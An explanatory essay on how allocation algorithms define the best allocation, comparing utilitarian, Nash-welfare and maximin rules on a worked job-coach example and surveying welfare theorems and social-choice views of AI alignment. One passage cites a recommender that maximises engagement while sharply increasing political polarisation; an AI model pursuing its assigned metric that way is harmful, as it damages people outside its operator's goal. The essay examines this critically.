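# What counts as the best allocation when an AI assigns workers, budgets and road space

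## What an allocation system is told to maximise

Resource allocation means deciding who gets how much of something scarce, such as nurses, road space, public money or places on a training course. The allocator is whoever or whatever decides, which can be a person, a committee or a computer program. Programs now do a fair amount of this work for public bodies. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) mention algorithms that direct tutoring to students at risk of dropping out, allocate public housing and pick out vulnerable communities for early access to a new vaccine.

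Someone has to define "best" before an allocation program can search for the best allocation. People disagree about the definition, and did so long before computers. Faster search and better forecasts help a program find the best allocation under a given definition, but they don't supply one.

### The parts of an optimiser

An optimiser is a program that searches possible decisions for the one with the best score. An employment agency might use one to assign six job coaches to three districts. The decision variables are the quantities the program can set, here the number of coaches in each district. The constraints are conditions that every permitted allocation must meet, here that each district gets a whole number of coaches and the total is no more than six. The objective function is the quantity the program maximises or minimises, such as the number of people who find work. Predictions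 supply values that aren't yet known, such as how many people one coach would place in work in each district.

Usually a machine-learning model makes the predictions and a separate optimisation model turns them into a decision. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017) describes this as common practice. The unknown numbers can also be in the constraints. *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (2025) addresses this case. If an agency plans for six coaches and only five turn up, it can't carry out the plan, even if the plan scored well.

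Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues put the whole thing in one line:

maximise E[u(y, π(x))] subject to E[π(x)] ≤ α

Here x is what the agency knows about a person, π(x) is the chance that this person gets help, y is the outcome of interest, and E is an average over the population. The share of people the programme can serve is α. The utility function u represents the planner's goal. In an example about job seekers, u gives one point for each person helped whose risk of long-term unemployment is above a cutoff. Both u and α are inputs to the formula. The paper's main criticism is that researchers tend to treat the capacity limit as fixed, although it is a budget decision that can matter more than clever targeting.

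### Six coaches, three districts

Suppose each coach places 12 people in work in the first district, 6 in the second and 4 in the third. (Suppose also that the sixth coach in a district does as well as the first. In real life returns would probably fall off, and the results below would be less extreme.) Three well-known rules for choosing an allocation are these:

- The utilitarian rule: choose the allocation with the largest sum of individual benefits.
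- Nash welfare: choose the allocation with the largest product of individual benefits, or equivalently the largest sum of their logarithms.
- The maximin rule: choose the allocation in which the worst-off person or group does best.

With the districts as the groups that benefit, the rules give three different answers.

| Rule | Coaches per district | People placed per district | Total placed | Product | Fewest placed in any district |
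|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 6, 0, 0 | 72, 0, 0 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | 2, 2, 2 | 24, 12, 8 | 44 | 2,304 | 8 |
| Maximin | 1, 2, 3 | 12, 12, 12 | 36 | 1,728 | 12 |

Every row uses the same data, and each is optimal by its own rule. Someone who thinks 72, 0, 0 is outrageous must therefore be objecting to the rule that counts only total placements.

This pattern is fairly general. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) notes that when some recipients benefit far more than others, maximising the sum steers resources towards them, while the maximin rule steers resources to those who benefit little. The price of fairness is the share of the largest possible total that a fairness rule gives up. Nash welfare gives up 28 of 72 placements here, about 39%, and maximin gives up half.

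Hardly anyone rejects the criterion of Pareto improvement, which favours any change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Of the 84 ways to deploy up to six coaches, 56 leave at least one coach idle. Sending an idle coach to any district is a Pareto improvement, so the criterion rules out those 56 plans. It cannot rank the remaining 28, which include all three rows of the table, because in each of them a gain for one district means taking a coach from another. To choose among them, somebody has to weigh one district's gain against another's loss. Economists call a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another person's loss an interpersonal comparison.

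Nor are these three the only candidates. A rule that turns the well-being of each person into one score for the whole group is a social welfare function, and *Budget-feasible Maximum Nash Social Welfare Allocation is Almost Envy-free* (2020) places all three rules in a single family of them:

M(p) = ((v₁ᵖ + v₂ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The v's are the benefits to each of n recipients. At p = 1 the formula is the plain average, which ranks allocations as the sum does. As p falls to 0 it becomes Nash welfare (in the form of a geometric mean), and as p approaches minus infinity it becomes the minimum. The lower p is, the more extra weight the formula gives to those with little. For the coaches, p = ½ gives a fourth answer of 3, 2 and 1 coaches, with 52 people placed. At p = −1 the Nash and maximin rows tie exactly. The agency can't determine p from data about the districts, though welfare theory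 has theorems about which rules are compatible with which principles.

The rules sometimes agree. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) describes a case in which any reasonable rule gives the largest piece to Alex, the next largest to Blair, and so on. It calls a problem "non-degenerate" only when the optimal allocations differ between rules. If each coach placed 6 people regardless of district, two coaches per district would be optimal under all three rules, though under the sum this plan would tie with every other plan that uses all six coaches.

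### When the system does as told

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines AI alignment as the problem of ensuring that AI systems act in ways consistent with human intentions, preferences and normative constraints. A misaligned system pursues something else, perhaps because its designers described the goal badly or because it learned a different goal in training.

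A system can do exactly what its operator asked and still have an alignment problem. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it pursues goals consistent with those of society and takes account of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a recommendation model meets its assigned goal of maximising engagement on a social network but harms other people by sharply increasing political polarisation. The developer learns of this effect but doesn't change the model.

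Allocation almost always sets some people's interests against others', because a coach sent to the first district is unavailable to the third. If an agency director wanted the most placements and got 72, 0, 0 across the three districts, the system is directly aligned, but a job seeker in the third district still has a grievance. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) concludes that once an algorithm's decisions affect more than one person, aligning it is a problem of social choice, the study of how to get one decision out of many people's conflicting preferences.

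### Three choices inside a criterion

Every criterion for allocation involves choosing what to measure, how to combine the measurements across people, and who decides. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the choices for AI systems that would follow the aggregate views of society in nearly the same way, into measurement, aggregation and standing (whose values go into the process).

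The table counts placements. The agency could have counted jobs that last a year, or wages, and the figures 12, 6 and 4 would have been different. It could also have counted only certain people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, observe that employment agencies often prioritise the people in greatest need rather than try to optimise average outcomes. Their measure of success is the share of the worst-off whom the agency reaches, so screening someone who turns out not to need help does not lower the agency's score. That seems acceptable for an interview but less so for an expensive course with few places. Any such count is a proxy measure, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal people care about, and using a proxy creates further problems.

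The result also depends on whether the agency scores districts or individual job seekers. Suppose it scores each job seeker 1 for a job and 0 for none. If at least one person stays out of work under every plan, the minimum and the product are both 0 for all 28 allocations, so maximin and Nash welfare can't rank them. The allocation 72, 0, 0 still has the highest sum.

The reasons for choosing a rule to combine people's welfare into one score can have little to do with fairness. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) uses the sum, while acknowledging that it gives the same score to a world where half the people have welfare 1 and half have 0 as to a world where everyone has 0.5. The reason is mathematical. The paper concerns differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect a program's output. A single person at zero reduces both the product and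 the minimum to zero, whereas one person can change a sum of bounded numbers only by a limited amount. That is a good reason for a research paper to start with the sum, but an agency that copied the objective would be adopting a view of how welfare should be distributed that nobody had chosen on grounds of fairness.

Baum argues that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", because any process for gathering views starts with someone deciding whose views to gather. He compares this to women's suffrage, which in the United States and other countries first passed by the votes of men. One of his examples is a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants, who like to arrive early. Almost everyone else would prefer lower energy use and less pollution, but they have no say in what the car learns. He cites a finding that programming alone can change such a car's energy efficiency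 per mile by 13%.

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) make a similar point about the combining step, which they call "a normative decision in its own right". (The Baum cited earlier is Seth.) They argue that a designer who replaces explicit moral theory with a poll of human preferences still makes a moral choice, but one that is harder to see.

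Others are more hopeful. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that researchers have spent decades since the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem comparing the advantages and drawbacks of ways to aggregate preferences, so a designer doesn't have to start from nothing. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if each person's utility is a linear function of a fixed list of features, maximising a weighted sum of utilities becomes linear optimisation over a convex set of achievable effects, for which standard methods exist. Their framework also allows caps on the harm to any individual or group, with protection of the worst-off as a special case. They illustrate it with real preferences about kidney allocation and charitable food distribution, among other things.

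Seth Baum's argument is not an objection to the mathematics. Somebody still has to supply the weights and caps, and the tool makes it much easier to see whom each setting would affect and how. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) doubts that social choice procedures can settle standing, measurement and aggregation by themselves, and considers voting, discussion and civic engagement as another route. It argues that a democratic process can give a principle legitimacy because people have actively endorsed that principle.

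### Bad forecasts, hard sums and real disagreement

A complaint about an allocation may be about the forecasts, about the computing or about the criterion, and the remedies have nothing in common.

A clerk could check the agency's 28 plans by hand, but the number of plans grows rapidly when there are many people and many indivisible items, and some rules become harder to optimise than others. *FairFRESH* (2026), a system that recommends food to households, offers all three rules and reports that exact optimisation is intractable for Nash welfare and maximin. It therefore uses a greedy procedure, which hands out one item at a time and takes the best available step. The procedure guarantees at least half of the largest possible sum. For Nash welfare the guarantee is a third, and it applies to a smoothed version of the objective, not to the product itself. *Improved Hardness Results for Nash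 Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (2026) studies the barriers to close approximation, and its results depend on an unproved conjecture in computer science. More computing power can bring a program closer to the optimum of the rule it has been given.

Suppose the forecast of 12 placements per coach in the first district was wrong and the true figure is 5. Using the wrong figure, the utilitarian rule sends all six coaches there and places 30 people, when the second district would have yielded 36. That is a failure by the rule's own standard, and better data would fix it. With the corrected figure, the utilitarian rule puts all six coaches in the second district, while the maximin rule changes to two coaches in each district, which is also the Nash allocation. Better data narrows the disagreement here but doesn't end it. If the true figure had been 9, none of the three allocations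 would have changed. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* builds on this sort of observation by training the forecasting model while taking the objective and constraints into account, so which forecast is better can depend on what it is used for.

An agency that spends money on forecasts also has less to spend on coaches. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo compared small improvements in prediction with small increases in the number of people an agency can screen, first in a mathematical model and then on records of hundreds of thousands of German job seekers. Screening more people generally did more to reach the worst-off, except where the predictor explained almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. They estimated that current systems explain around 20%. An agency's costs or its objective could still make better prediction the better investment. A seventh coach adds 12 placements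 under the utilitarian rule, but neither a seventh nor an eighth raises the maximin score, because lifting every district above 12 placements takes nine coaches.

Two sides can accept the same forecasts and the same computed optimum for each rule and still want different rows of the table, because they disagree about the criterion. Software can easily end up handling this disagreement as error. Halpern and colleagues show how this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for steering language models. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from their choices to give every response a score. The method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around one true answer. When annotators want different things, fitting the model combines their preferences, whether or not anyone intended it to. With unlimited data,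 a fully flexible reward model ranks responses exactly as the Borda count does, an eighteenth-century voting rule that scores each response by the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. That favours responses most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. Many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's answer. This may look like cleaning the data, but it changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win.

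## What welfare theory proves about ranking allocations

Welfare theory, a part of economics and philosophy, studies how to rank outcomes for a group of people. Theorists write down axioms, which are conditions that any acceptable ranking should meet, and prove which rules meet them. For an employment agency choosing between three ways to deploy its six coaches, the theorems are useful mainly because they show what someone has to assume to favour each one.

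### From three axioms to a single score

Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, explain the main results to engineers who automate the sharing of water, road space, grid capacity and the like. They describe each person by a cost function, which puts a number on how badly off that person is under each outcome, so lower is better. (A district's cost could be minus the number of people placed there.) They want a method that turns every possible set of individual costs into a social ranking, an ordering of the outcomes for the whole group. The ranking must be complete, so that any two outcomes either tie or have a winner, and transitive, so that if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z. They add three axioms:

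- The Pareto principle: if everyone has a strictly lower cost under x than under y, then x ranks above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of x against y depends only on people's costs at x and at y, and not on their costs at some other outcome.
- Continuity: if x is at least as good as y for a whole series of cost figures that close in on some limit, then x is still at least as good as y at the limit.

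If there are at least three possible outcomes, any method that satisfies all this amounts to scoring outcomes with one continuous function C of the individual costs. This is the welfarism theorem. In symbols, with Jᵢ(x) for the cost of outcome x to person i:

x is at least as good as y exactly when C(J₁(x), …, Jₙ(x)) ≤ C(J₁(y), …, Jₙ(y))

Suppose outcome z places exactly the same burden on each person as outcome x. If z's burden were slightly lower for everyone, z would rank above x by the Pareto principle. As that difference shrinks to zero, continuity implies that z is still at least as good as x. The same argument works with x and z swapped, so the two tie. Any outcome that ranks above x therefore also ranks above z, and independence extends this to every other set of burdens in which the same figures appear. The ranking can therefore depend only on the burdens, not on which outcome is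 which or on any other feature of the outcomes.

The axioms exclude some methods that people might well use. To treat everyone evenly, for example, a designer could divide each person's cost by the range of costs that person might face, then add the results. Hall and colleagues show that this method can change how two options rank when only a third option changes. In their example, two people have costs of (2, 4) at x, (4, 2) at y and (3, 3) at z. Both ranges are 2, so x and y tie with a score of 3 each. If z changes to (1, 8), the ranges become 3 and 6, and x wins with a lower score, 4/3 against 5/3 for y, though neither person's cost at x or y has changed. Anyone who can add a bad option can therefore influence the result.

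The theorem leaves the choice of C wide open. The sum passes, the minimum passes, and so do infinitely many other functions.

### Comparing one person's number with another's

Theorists narrow the choice by asking which comparisons between people make sense. If the agency has no basis for some comparison, rewriting the figures in a way that changes only that comparison shouldn't affect the ranking. The fewer comparisons the agency can make, the more rewritings must leave its ranking unchanged.

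*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) quotes Kenneth Arrow's claim, from his 1951 book, that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". His theorem therefore uses only each person's own ordering of the options. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual orderings into a complete and transitive social ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, satisfying independence and avoiding a dictator. Independence means that the social ranking of any two options depends only on how each person orders those two. A dictator is a person whose preferences determine the social ranking regardless of what everyone else wants.

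Majority voting can fail to rank allocations. Suppose the three districts vote on three plans for deploying the coaches, and each district wants as many coaches as it can get. Plan A gives districts 1, 2 and 3 respectively 3, 2 and 1 coaches, plan B gives them 1, 3 and 2, and plan C gives them 2, 1 and 3. Districts 2 and 3 vote for B over A, districts 1 and 3 vote for C over B, and districts 1 and 2 vote for A over C. Every plan loses to another by two votes to one, so there is no ranking.

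The Borda count, which standard reward-model training reproduces, always yields a ranking but violates independence. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also covers a newer training method, Nash learning from human feedback, which is unrelated to Nash welfare. That method's solution is a "von Neumann winner", a lottery that no option beats more than half the time. For the three plans above, the lottery gives each plan a one-in-three chance. The agency could use it to choose a plan, but would still have no ranking.

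One might hope that richer information about each person would help, such as how much more a farmer gains from a second hour of irrigation than from a third. It doesn't, so long as each person's figures have their own unit and their own zero point. Hall and colleagues cite a classic result that the only methods left are dictatorships. None at all survives if the ranking must also ignore who is who, a condition known as anonymity. (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, an earlier paper from much the same group, state flatly that no method exists. A dictatorship does satisfy the Pareto principle, independence and continuity, so the later wording is the right one.)

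Arrow's theorem depends on a ban on comparing one person's gains with another's losses. The economist Amartya Sen showed that more rules become available once some comparisons are allowed. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) therefore overstates the theorem when it reads it as showing that there is "no logically coherent way to define the best interest of society" that is also fair, consistent and non-dictatorial. Eckersley, who is sceptical of tidy objective functions, notes in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that the ban may not apply to AI systems. But an AI system can't infer the comparisons from people's choices, which reveal only what each person prefers for themselves, so someone has to judge whether one person's gain is bigger than another's loss.

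Suppose the agency can compare gains across districts, judging, for example, that one more placement in the third district is worth as much as one more in the first, or twice as much. The permissible functions are then weighted sums of individual utilities, and anonymity makes the weights equal, which gives the utilitarian rule. In 1955 John Harsanyi also derived a weighted sum, in which the weights determine how one person's gains compare with another's. He assumed that individuals and society both choose between gambles by expected utility, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is.

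Suppose instead that the agency can tell who is worse off than whom but not by how much. This isn't quite enough to establish maximin, though people often say it is. The three axioms and anonymity allow the agency to rank outcomes by how well off the person in some fixed position is, but they don't require that to be the worst-off position. The agency may consider only the best-off district, in which case it picks 6, 0, 0, or only the middle district, in which case it picks 2, 4, 0 and places 24, 24 and 0 people. Hall and colleagues derive maximin by adding an equity axiom, under which a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person is never a change for the worse if it keeps the two in the same order and affects nobody else. Anyone who rejects maximin should probably question this axiom. Because the agency can't compare the sizes of gains and losses, the axiom has to allow a transfer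 even when the better-off person loses a great deal and the worse-off person gains very little.

If both gains and levels are comparable, the permissible rules take the average cost and add a term that depends on how far individuals are from it. One such rule, restated for benefits, scores an allocation as (1 − γ) times the average plus γ times the minimum, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. For the coaches, the best plan under this rule is 6, 0, 0 for every γ below one half and 1, 2, 3 for every γ above it. A plan in between can only tie for best, and only when γ is exactly one half.

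Nash welfare follows in the remaining case, where each recipient's benefits have their own unit that can't be converted into anyone else's, but zero has a definite meaning for each of them. Shilov and colleagues list the permissible rule here as the product of benefits, each raised to an exponent, and anonymity makes the exponents equal. When there is no natural zero, the designer can supply one by choosing a benchmark outcome that is bad for everyone and measuring improvements from it. This departs from the independence axiom, because the ranking of x and y then also depends on how recipients fare at the benchmark. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) similarly uses reference points for electricity producers. Hall and colleagues accept the departure because it is deliberate and open to inspection.

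One can see these assumptions at work by tampering with the agency's figures and recomputing the best plan with whole coaches.

| Change to the figures | Utilitarian | Nash welfare | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Each third-district placement counts four times | 0, 0, 6 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 20 extra placements go on the third district's total | 6, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | 2, 4, 0 |
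| Square root of every district's total | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |

Perhaps people in the third district have been out of work longest, and a manager decides that each placement there should count four times. A coach is then worth 16 in the third district against 12 in the first, and the utilitarian rule moves every coach from one end of the county to the other. Only 24 people find work. The product of placements becomes four times larger for every plan, so the same plan wins and the Nash answer stays at 2, 2, 2. (Maximin sends the third district fewer coaches than before, because on the new figures it is no longer so badly off.)

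Whether the Nash result is desirable depends on where the factor of four came from. If district managers report their own figures, the result protects against exaggeration, and Shilov and colleagues give self-reported costs as one reason to doubt comparisons between people. If a job in the third district really matters four times as much, the Nash rule makes no use of that fact. To favour the third district under this rule, an agency must change the exponents. Exponents of 1, 1 and 4 give a split of 1, 1 and 4 coaches.

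The third row shows the effect of changing the zero point. Suppose 20 people in the third district would find work without a coach, and the agency counts them. The utilitarian choice stays the same, since every plan's total rises by 20. Under the other two rules, the third district now gets no coaches. If the agency instead measures improvement over having no coaches, the 20 drop out and Nash welfare again selects 2, 2, 2. So an agency that adopts Nash welfare to avoid comparing districts still has to choose the zero point for measuring each district's gains.

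Shilov and colleagues apply this to irrigation. Farmers grow different crops on different soils, so a regulator can't say whether a litre of water does more good on one farm than on another. If farmer i gains qᵢ per unit of water, receives xᵢ units and holds a water right of cᵢ, the rule is to maximise the product of (qᵢxᵢ)^cᵢ over all farmers. The unknown q's multiply every plan's score by the same amount, so they don't affect which plan ranks highest. The best plan divides the water among farmers in proportion to their water rights, as many irrigation districts already do.

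### Between the sum and the minimum

Network engineers who share out bandwidth have long used a family of rules with one adjustable number, which covers all three of the agency's candidates. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the formula. Maximise the sum of U(v) over all recipients, where v is a recipient's benefit and

U(v) = v^(1−α) / (1−α) if α ≠ 1, and U(v) = ln v if α = 1

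(This α is unrelated to the capacity limit earlier written with the same symbol.) This is the power-mean family M(p) again with α = 1 − p, so the sum is at α = 0, Nash welfare is at α = 1, and maximin is the limit as α grows. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, trace the family to economist Anthony Atkinson's 1970 work on inequality.

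Suppose coaches can split their time between districts. At the best allocation, moving a small part of a coach's week from one district to another can't raise total welfare. If a coach places rᵢ people in district i and the district has xᵢ coaches, rᵢ × (rᵢxᵢ)^(−α) must therefore be the same in every district that gets any coaching. Solving for xᵢ gives coaches in proportion to rᵢ^((1−α)/α). For α = 2 the exponent is −1/2, so the shares are proportional to 1/√12, 1/√6 and 1/√4, or 0.289, 0.408 and 0.5. With six coaches, the districts get about 1.45, 2.05 and 2.51. The coaches place about 17.4, 12.3 and 10.0 people, 39.7 altogether.

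The price of fairness, as a share of the 72 placements that the plain sum achieves, rises with α.

| Rule | Coaches per district | Total placed | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (utilitarian) | 6, 0, 0 | 72 | 0% |
| α = ½ | 3.27, 1.64, 1.09 | 53.5 | 26% |
| α = 1 (Nash welfare) | 2, 2, 2 | 44 | 39% |
| α = 2 | 1.45, 2.05, 2.51 | 39.7 | 45% |
| α → ∞ (maximin) | 1, 2, 3 | 36 | 50% |

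Switching from the sum to Nash welfare reduces placements by 28, and switching from Nash welfare to maximin reduces them by only 8 more.

Other papers may define the price of fairness differently. *Settling PROPm and PROPavg in Graphical Resource Allocation* (2026) defines it as the best total divided by the best fair total, taking the worst case over all possible problems. For this one problem, the ratio for maximin is 2.

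Maximin can lose much more than half of the maximum total. If a coach in the third district placed only 0.4 people, maximin would put about 5.45 of the six coaches there and place fewer than 7 people in total, a loss of 91%. Nash welfare would still send two coaches to each district and lose 49%. With constant returns and three districts, Nash welfare cannot lose more than two thirds, because an equal split always leaves a third of the coaches in the most productive district. This is a decent practical argument for Nash welfare over maximin where some recipients are very hard to help, though a committed defender of the worst-off will answer that maximin is meant to help those recipients.

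The loss from maximin can approach 100% in the worst case, but *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* proves that it vanishes in large markets where every recipient's value for every item is an independent draw from the same distribution, provided that the distribution's upper tail isn't too heavy. With many items available, nearly everyone can get some that they value almost as much as anyone does. The result depends heavily on the shared distribution, which means that nobody is systematically worse at turning resources into benefits. In the coach example, by contrast, the third district always gets 4 placements per coach while the first gets 12. An agency should find out which of these situations it is in before it cites the theorem to defend maximin.

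Values of α other than 0, 1 and infinity also require more comparisons. Multiplying everyone's benefits by the same number doesn't change the ranking, but multiplying only one district's benefits does, and so does adding a constant. The agency therefore needs a common unit and a meaningful zero. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) calls this ratio-scale measurement with full interpersonal comparability, which gives meaning to statements about who is better off, who gains more and who is above or below zero. An agency that picks α = 2 as a moderate compromise assumes more about people's welfare than one that picks the sum or Nash welfare.

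### Why minimising inequality can hurt everyone

Minimising the Gini coefficient, the most familiar measure of inequality, can select an allocation that is worse for everyone. Hall and colleagues give an example with two people. At x their costs are 1 and 2, and at y both costs are 3. The Gini coefficient is 1/6 at x and 0 at y, so a system that minimises it chooses y. Ranking by the Jain index, the coefficient of variation or the Hoover index also selects y.

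The agency could have the same problem if it told an optimiser only to minimise inequality. Sending 1, 2 and 3 coaches to the three districts places 12 people in each, with a Gini coefficient of 0. Sending 0.5, 1 and 1.5 coaches places only 6 in each and leaves three coaches with nothing to do, but the coefficient is still 0, so the optimiser could choose either plan.

The remedy is to combine inequality with the level of benefits or costs. One of the permissible rules in the fully comparable case multiplies the average cost by (1 + γG), where G is the Gini coefficient and γ is between 0 and 1. Lower scores are better. At γ = 1, the outcome with costs 1 and 2 scores 1.75 and the equal outcome scores 3, so the first correctly ranks higher. Pardeshi and colleagues use a related function for benefits, which sorts recipients from worst-off to best-off and adds up their benefits with weights that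 never increase along the line, and nobody's gain can lower the score. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, all three of the agency's original plans happen to score 72, but with weights of 4, 2 and 1, the plan with 1, 2 and 3 coaches scores highest.

These results count against making the Gini coefficient the whole objective, but not against reporting it or limiting how high it may go.

### When good principles go round in a circle

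Every rule so far gives a complete ranking. Eckersley argues that a system making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have one. His examples include medical resource allocation, risk assessment in criminal justice and autonomous weapons. He bases his argument on impossibility theorems from population ethics, the study of choices that affect how many people will exist and how well they will live.

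The simplest of these, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, starts roughly with a small population in which everyone is very happy. Suppose each of them becomes slightly happier, and many people are added whose lives are only just worth living. This is surely no worse, since the original people gained and the new ones have lives worth living. Next, suppose this population is replaced by one of the same size in which everyone has the same low but positive welfare. If the badly-off group was large enough, a person who dislikes inequality should find this at least as good. Raising everyone's welfare a little, while keeping it low, is then plainly better. But many people also believe that a very happy population is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Each step looks right, but together they imply that the first population is better than itself.

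Eckersley considers several responses. Letting a system learn its objective from human feedback doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking, because the people giving the feedback hold the same conflicting principles. Setting exchange rates between the conflicting aims only moves the problem to choosing the rates. Some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to build that into a powerful system while there is so little agreement about which to accept. He proposes letting the system's objective be uncertain.

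In one version the system has a partial ranking, in which two outcomes can be unequal without either being better. Eckersley proves that leaving a single comparison open can't break a circle. Suppose every step holds except the last, so w₁ is worse than or equal to w₂, w₂ is worse than or equal to w₃, and so on up to wₙ. By transitivity, w₁ is worse than or equal to wₙ, which settles the comparison that was supposed to be open. So at least two of the principles must give way to uncertainty. Someone who keeps the other three steps of Arrhenius's argument therefore can't leave only the choice between a small happy population and a huge miserable one open.

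In the other version, the system gives each comparison a probability. Any ordering of the populations gets at least one step in the circle wrong, so the steps' probabilities of error add up to at least 1. In a circle of n + 1 steps, some principle therefore has at least a 1/(n + 1) chance of being violated, which is at least one in four for the four steps above.

The proofs are sound, but they apply to fewer allocation problems than the argument suggests. When six coaches are assigned to a fixed list of job seekers, no decision changes who exists, and the sum, Nash welfare and maximin each rank every plan without contradiction. Circular rankings become a practical problem when a decision affects who will exist, such as when a health service weighs fertility treatment against palliative care. Eckersley expects similar results for other competing aims, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness,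 and cites published impossibility results about fairness in risk scores. For most of those aims, this is still a conjecture.

### Acting on a partial ranking

Another argument for incomplete rankings, which doesn't depend on circles, is that some values have no common measure. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held this about values such as liberty, equality and mercy, and *The Specification Trap* (2025) takes him to mean that there are no correct weights to find. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) gives a test for such cases. Suppose somebody prefers neither A nor B. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to A would make them prefer A. If they still have no preference after a small improvement, the options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. Wang's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn between joining the Free French and staying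 with his elderly mother. Learning that he would be slightly more useful to the Free French than he had thought wouldn't help him decide.

A system that maximises a weighted sum can never be in this position, because a sum always produces a winner or a tie. Wang argues that listing all the undominated options does no better, because the list includes easy choices along with hard ones. The agency's 28 undominated plans include (6, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 6), and a manager who finds one much worse than the other gets no help from seeing both on the list. The human data used to train AI systems don't separate hard choices from easy ones either. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the fact that annotators have to pick one of two answers and can't call them incomparable. Wang doubts that adding an "incomparable" button would fix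 this, because most people don't distinguish "incomparable" from "equal" or "not sure".

Deciding what to do next is harder. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option, treating the open options as equally good and researching the question further. He admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing, for example, is itself an allocation that leaves six coaches idle, which is worse for somebody and better for nobody than any of the 28 plans.

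Treating incomparable plans as equal is risky when the system acts more than once. The agency might move from 2, 2, 2 to 1, 2, 3, which is neither better nor worse by the Pareto criterion. It might then move to 2, 2, 1, which is again incomparable because the first district gains and the third loses. Each move seems harmless, but together they leave the agency with its original plan minus one coach.

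People can make the choice themselves when decisions are few and slow. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in the United States, in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of versions of seven schemes for distributing organs. They recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions and transport distances, removed the versions that did worse on every measure, and let policymakers choose among the rest. After that choice, a fixed formula ranks the patients for each organ. But a self-driving car trades off risks to different people many times a minute, and Wang accepts that returning all those decisions to the driver would be pointless and dangerous.

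Wang sketches a middle course in which the system uses several scoring functions with slightly different weights, acts when they all give the same answer, and flags the choice as hard when they don't. Suppose the agency thinks a third-district placement could reasonably count for between one and two placements elsewhere. Under the utilitarian rule, every weight in that range sends all six coaches to the first district, so the system has nothing to flag. If the reasonable range runs from one to four, the system flags the choice, because the answer changes at three. Raising the first district's rate from 12 to 13 would still leave different weights giving different answers, as should happen with an incommensurable choice under the small-improvement test. Wang hasn't built this system, and somebody would still have to set the range.

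### Choosing a rule by its axioms

An allocator still has to act, so its designer must choose a rule and can at least state the reasons for it. Hall and colleagues propose a four-step procedure. The designer first defines the feasible outcomes and each person's cost function. The second step is to decide which comparisons between people are justified, which narrows the rule to one class. The third is to set whatever that class leaves open, such as weights, exponents, a benchmark or the strength of an inequality term. Finally, the designer computes the best outcome and publishes the assumptions along with the result.

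One application of the axiomatic approach is solar power. Grid operators sometimes have to refuse electricity from solar panels because the lines can't carry it. Texas refused about 8% of its potential solar output in 2018. An operator could minimise the total refused, minimise the largest amount refused from any one producer, or maximise the sum of the logarithms of the amounts it accepts. Engineers have proposed rules like these without much argument for one over another. Under the axiomatic approach, the choice depends on what the operator knows. If all the producers have identical rooftop panels and face the same tariff, losing a unit affects each of them equally, and minimising the total makes sense. If a lost unit hurts some producers more than others and the operator can't check how much, it should use the logarithmic rule, with a complete shutdown as the benchmark. If it can tell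 only which producer suffers most, it should protect that producer.

This is better than picking a formula for its familiarity. A producer who loses out can see what the operator assumed and challenge it, which is much harder when the only explanation is that the software found the optimum. Axioms can also expose faults in methods that nobody thought of as voting rules, and Halpern and colleagues survey such results for training from human feedback. Shilov and colleagues point out that the reasoning also works in reverse, so an agency determined to maximise the total must collect information good enough to compare people's gains.

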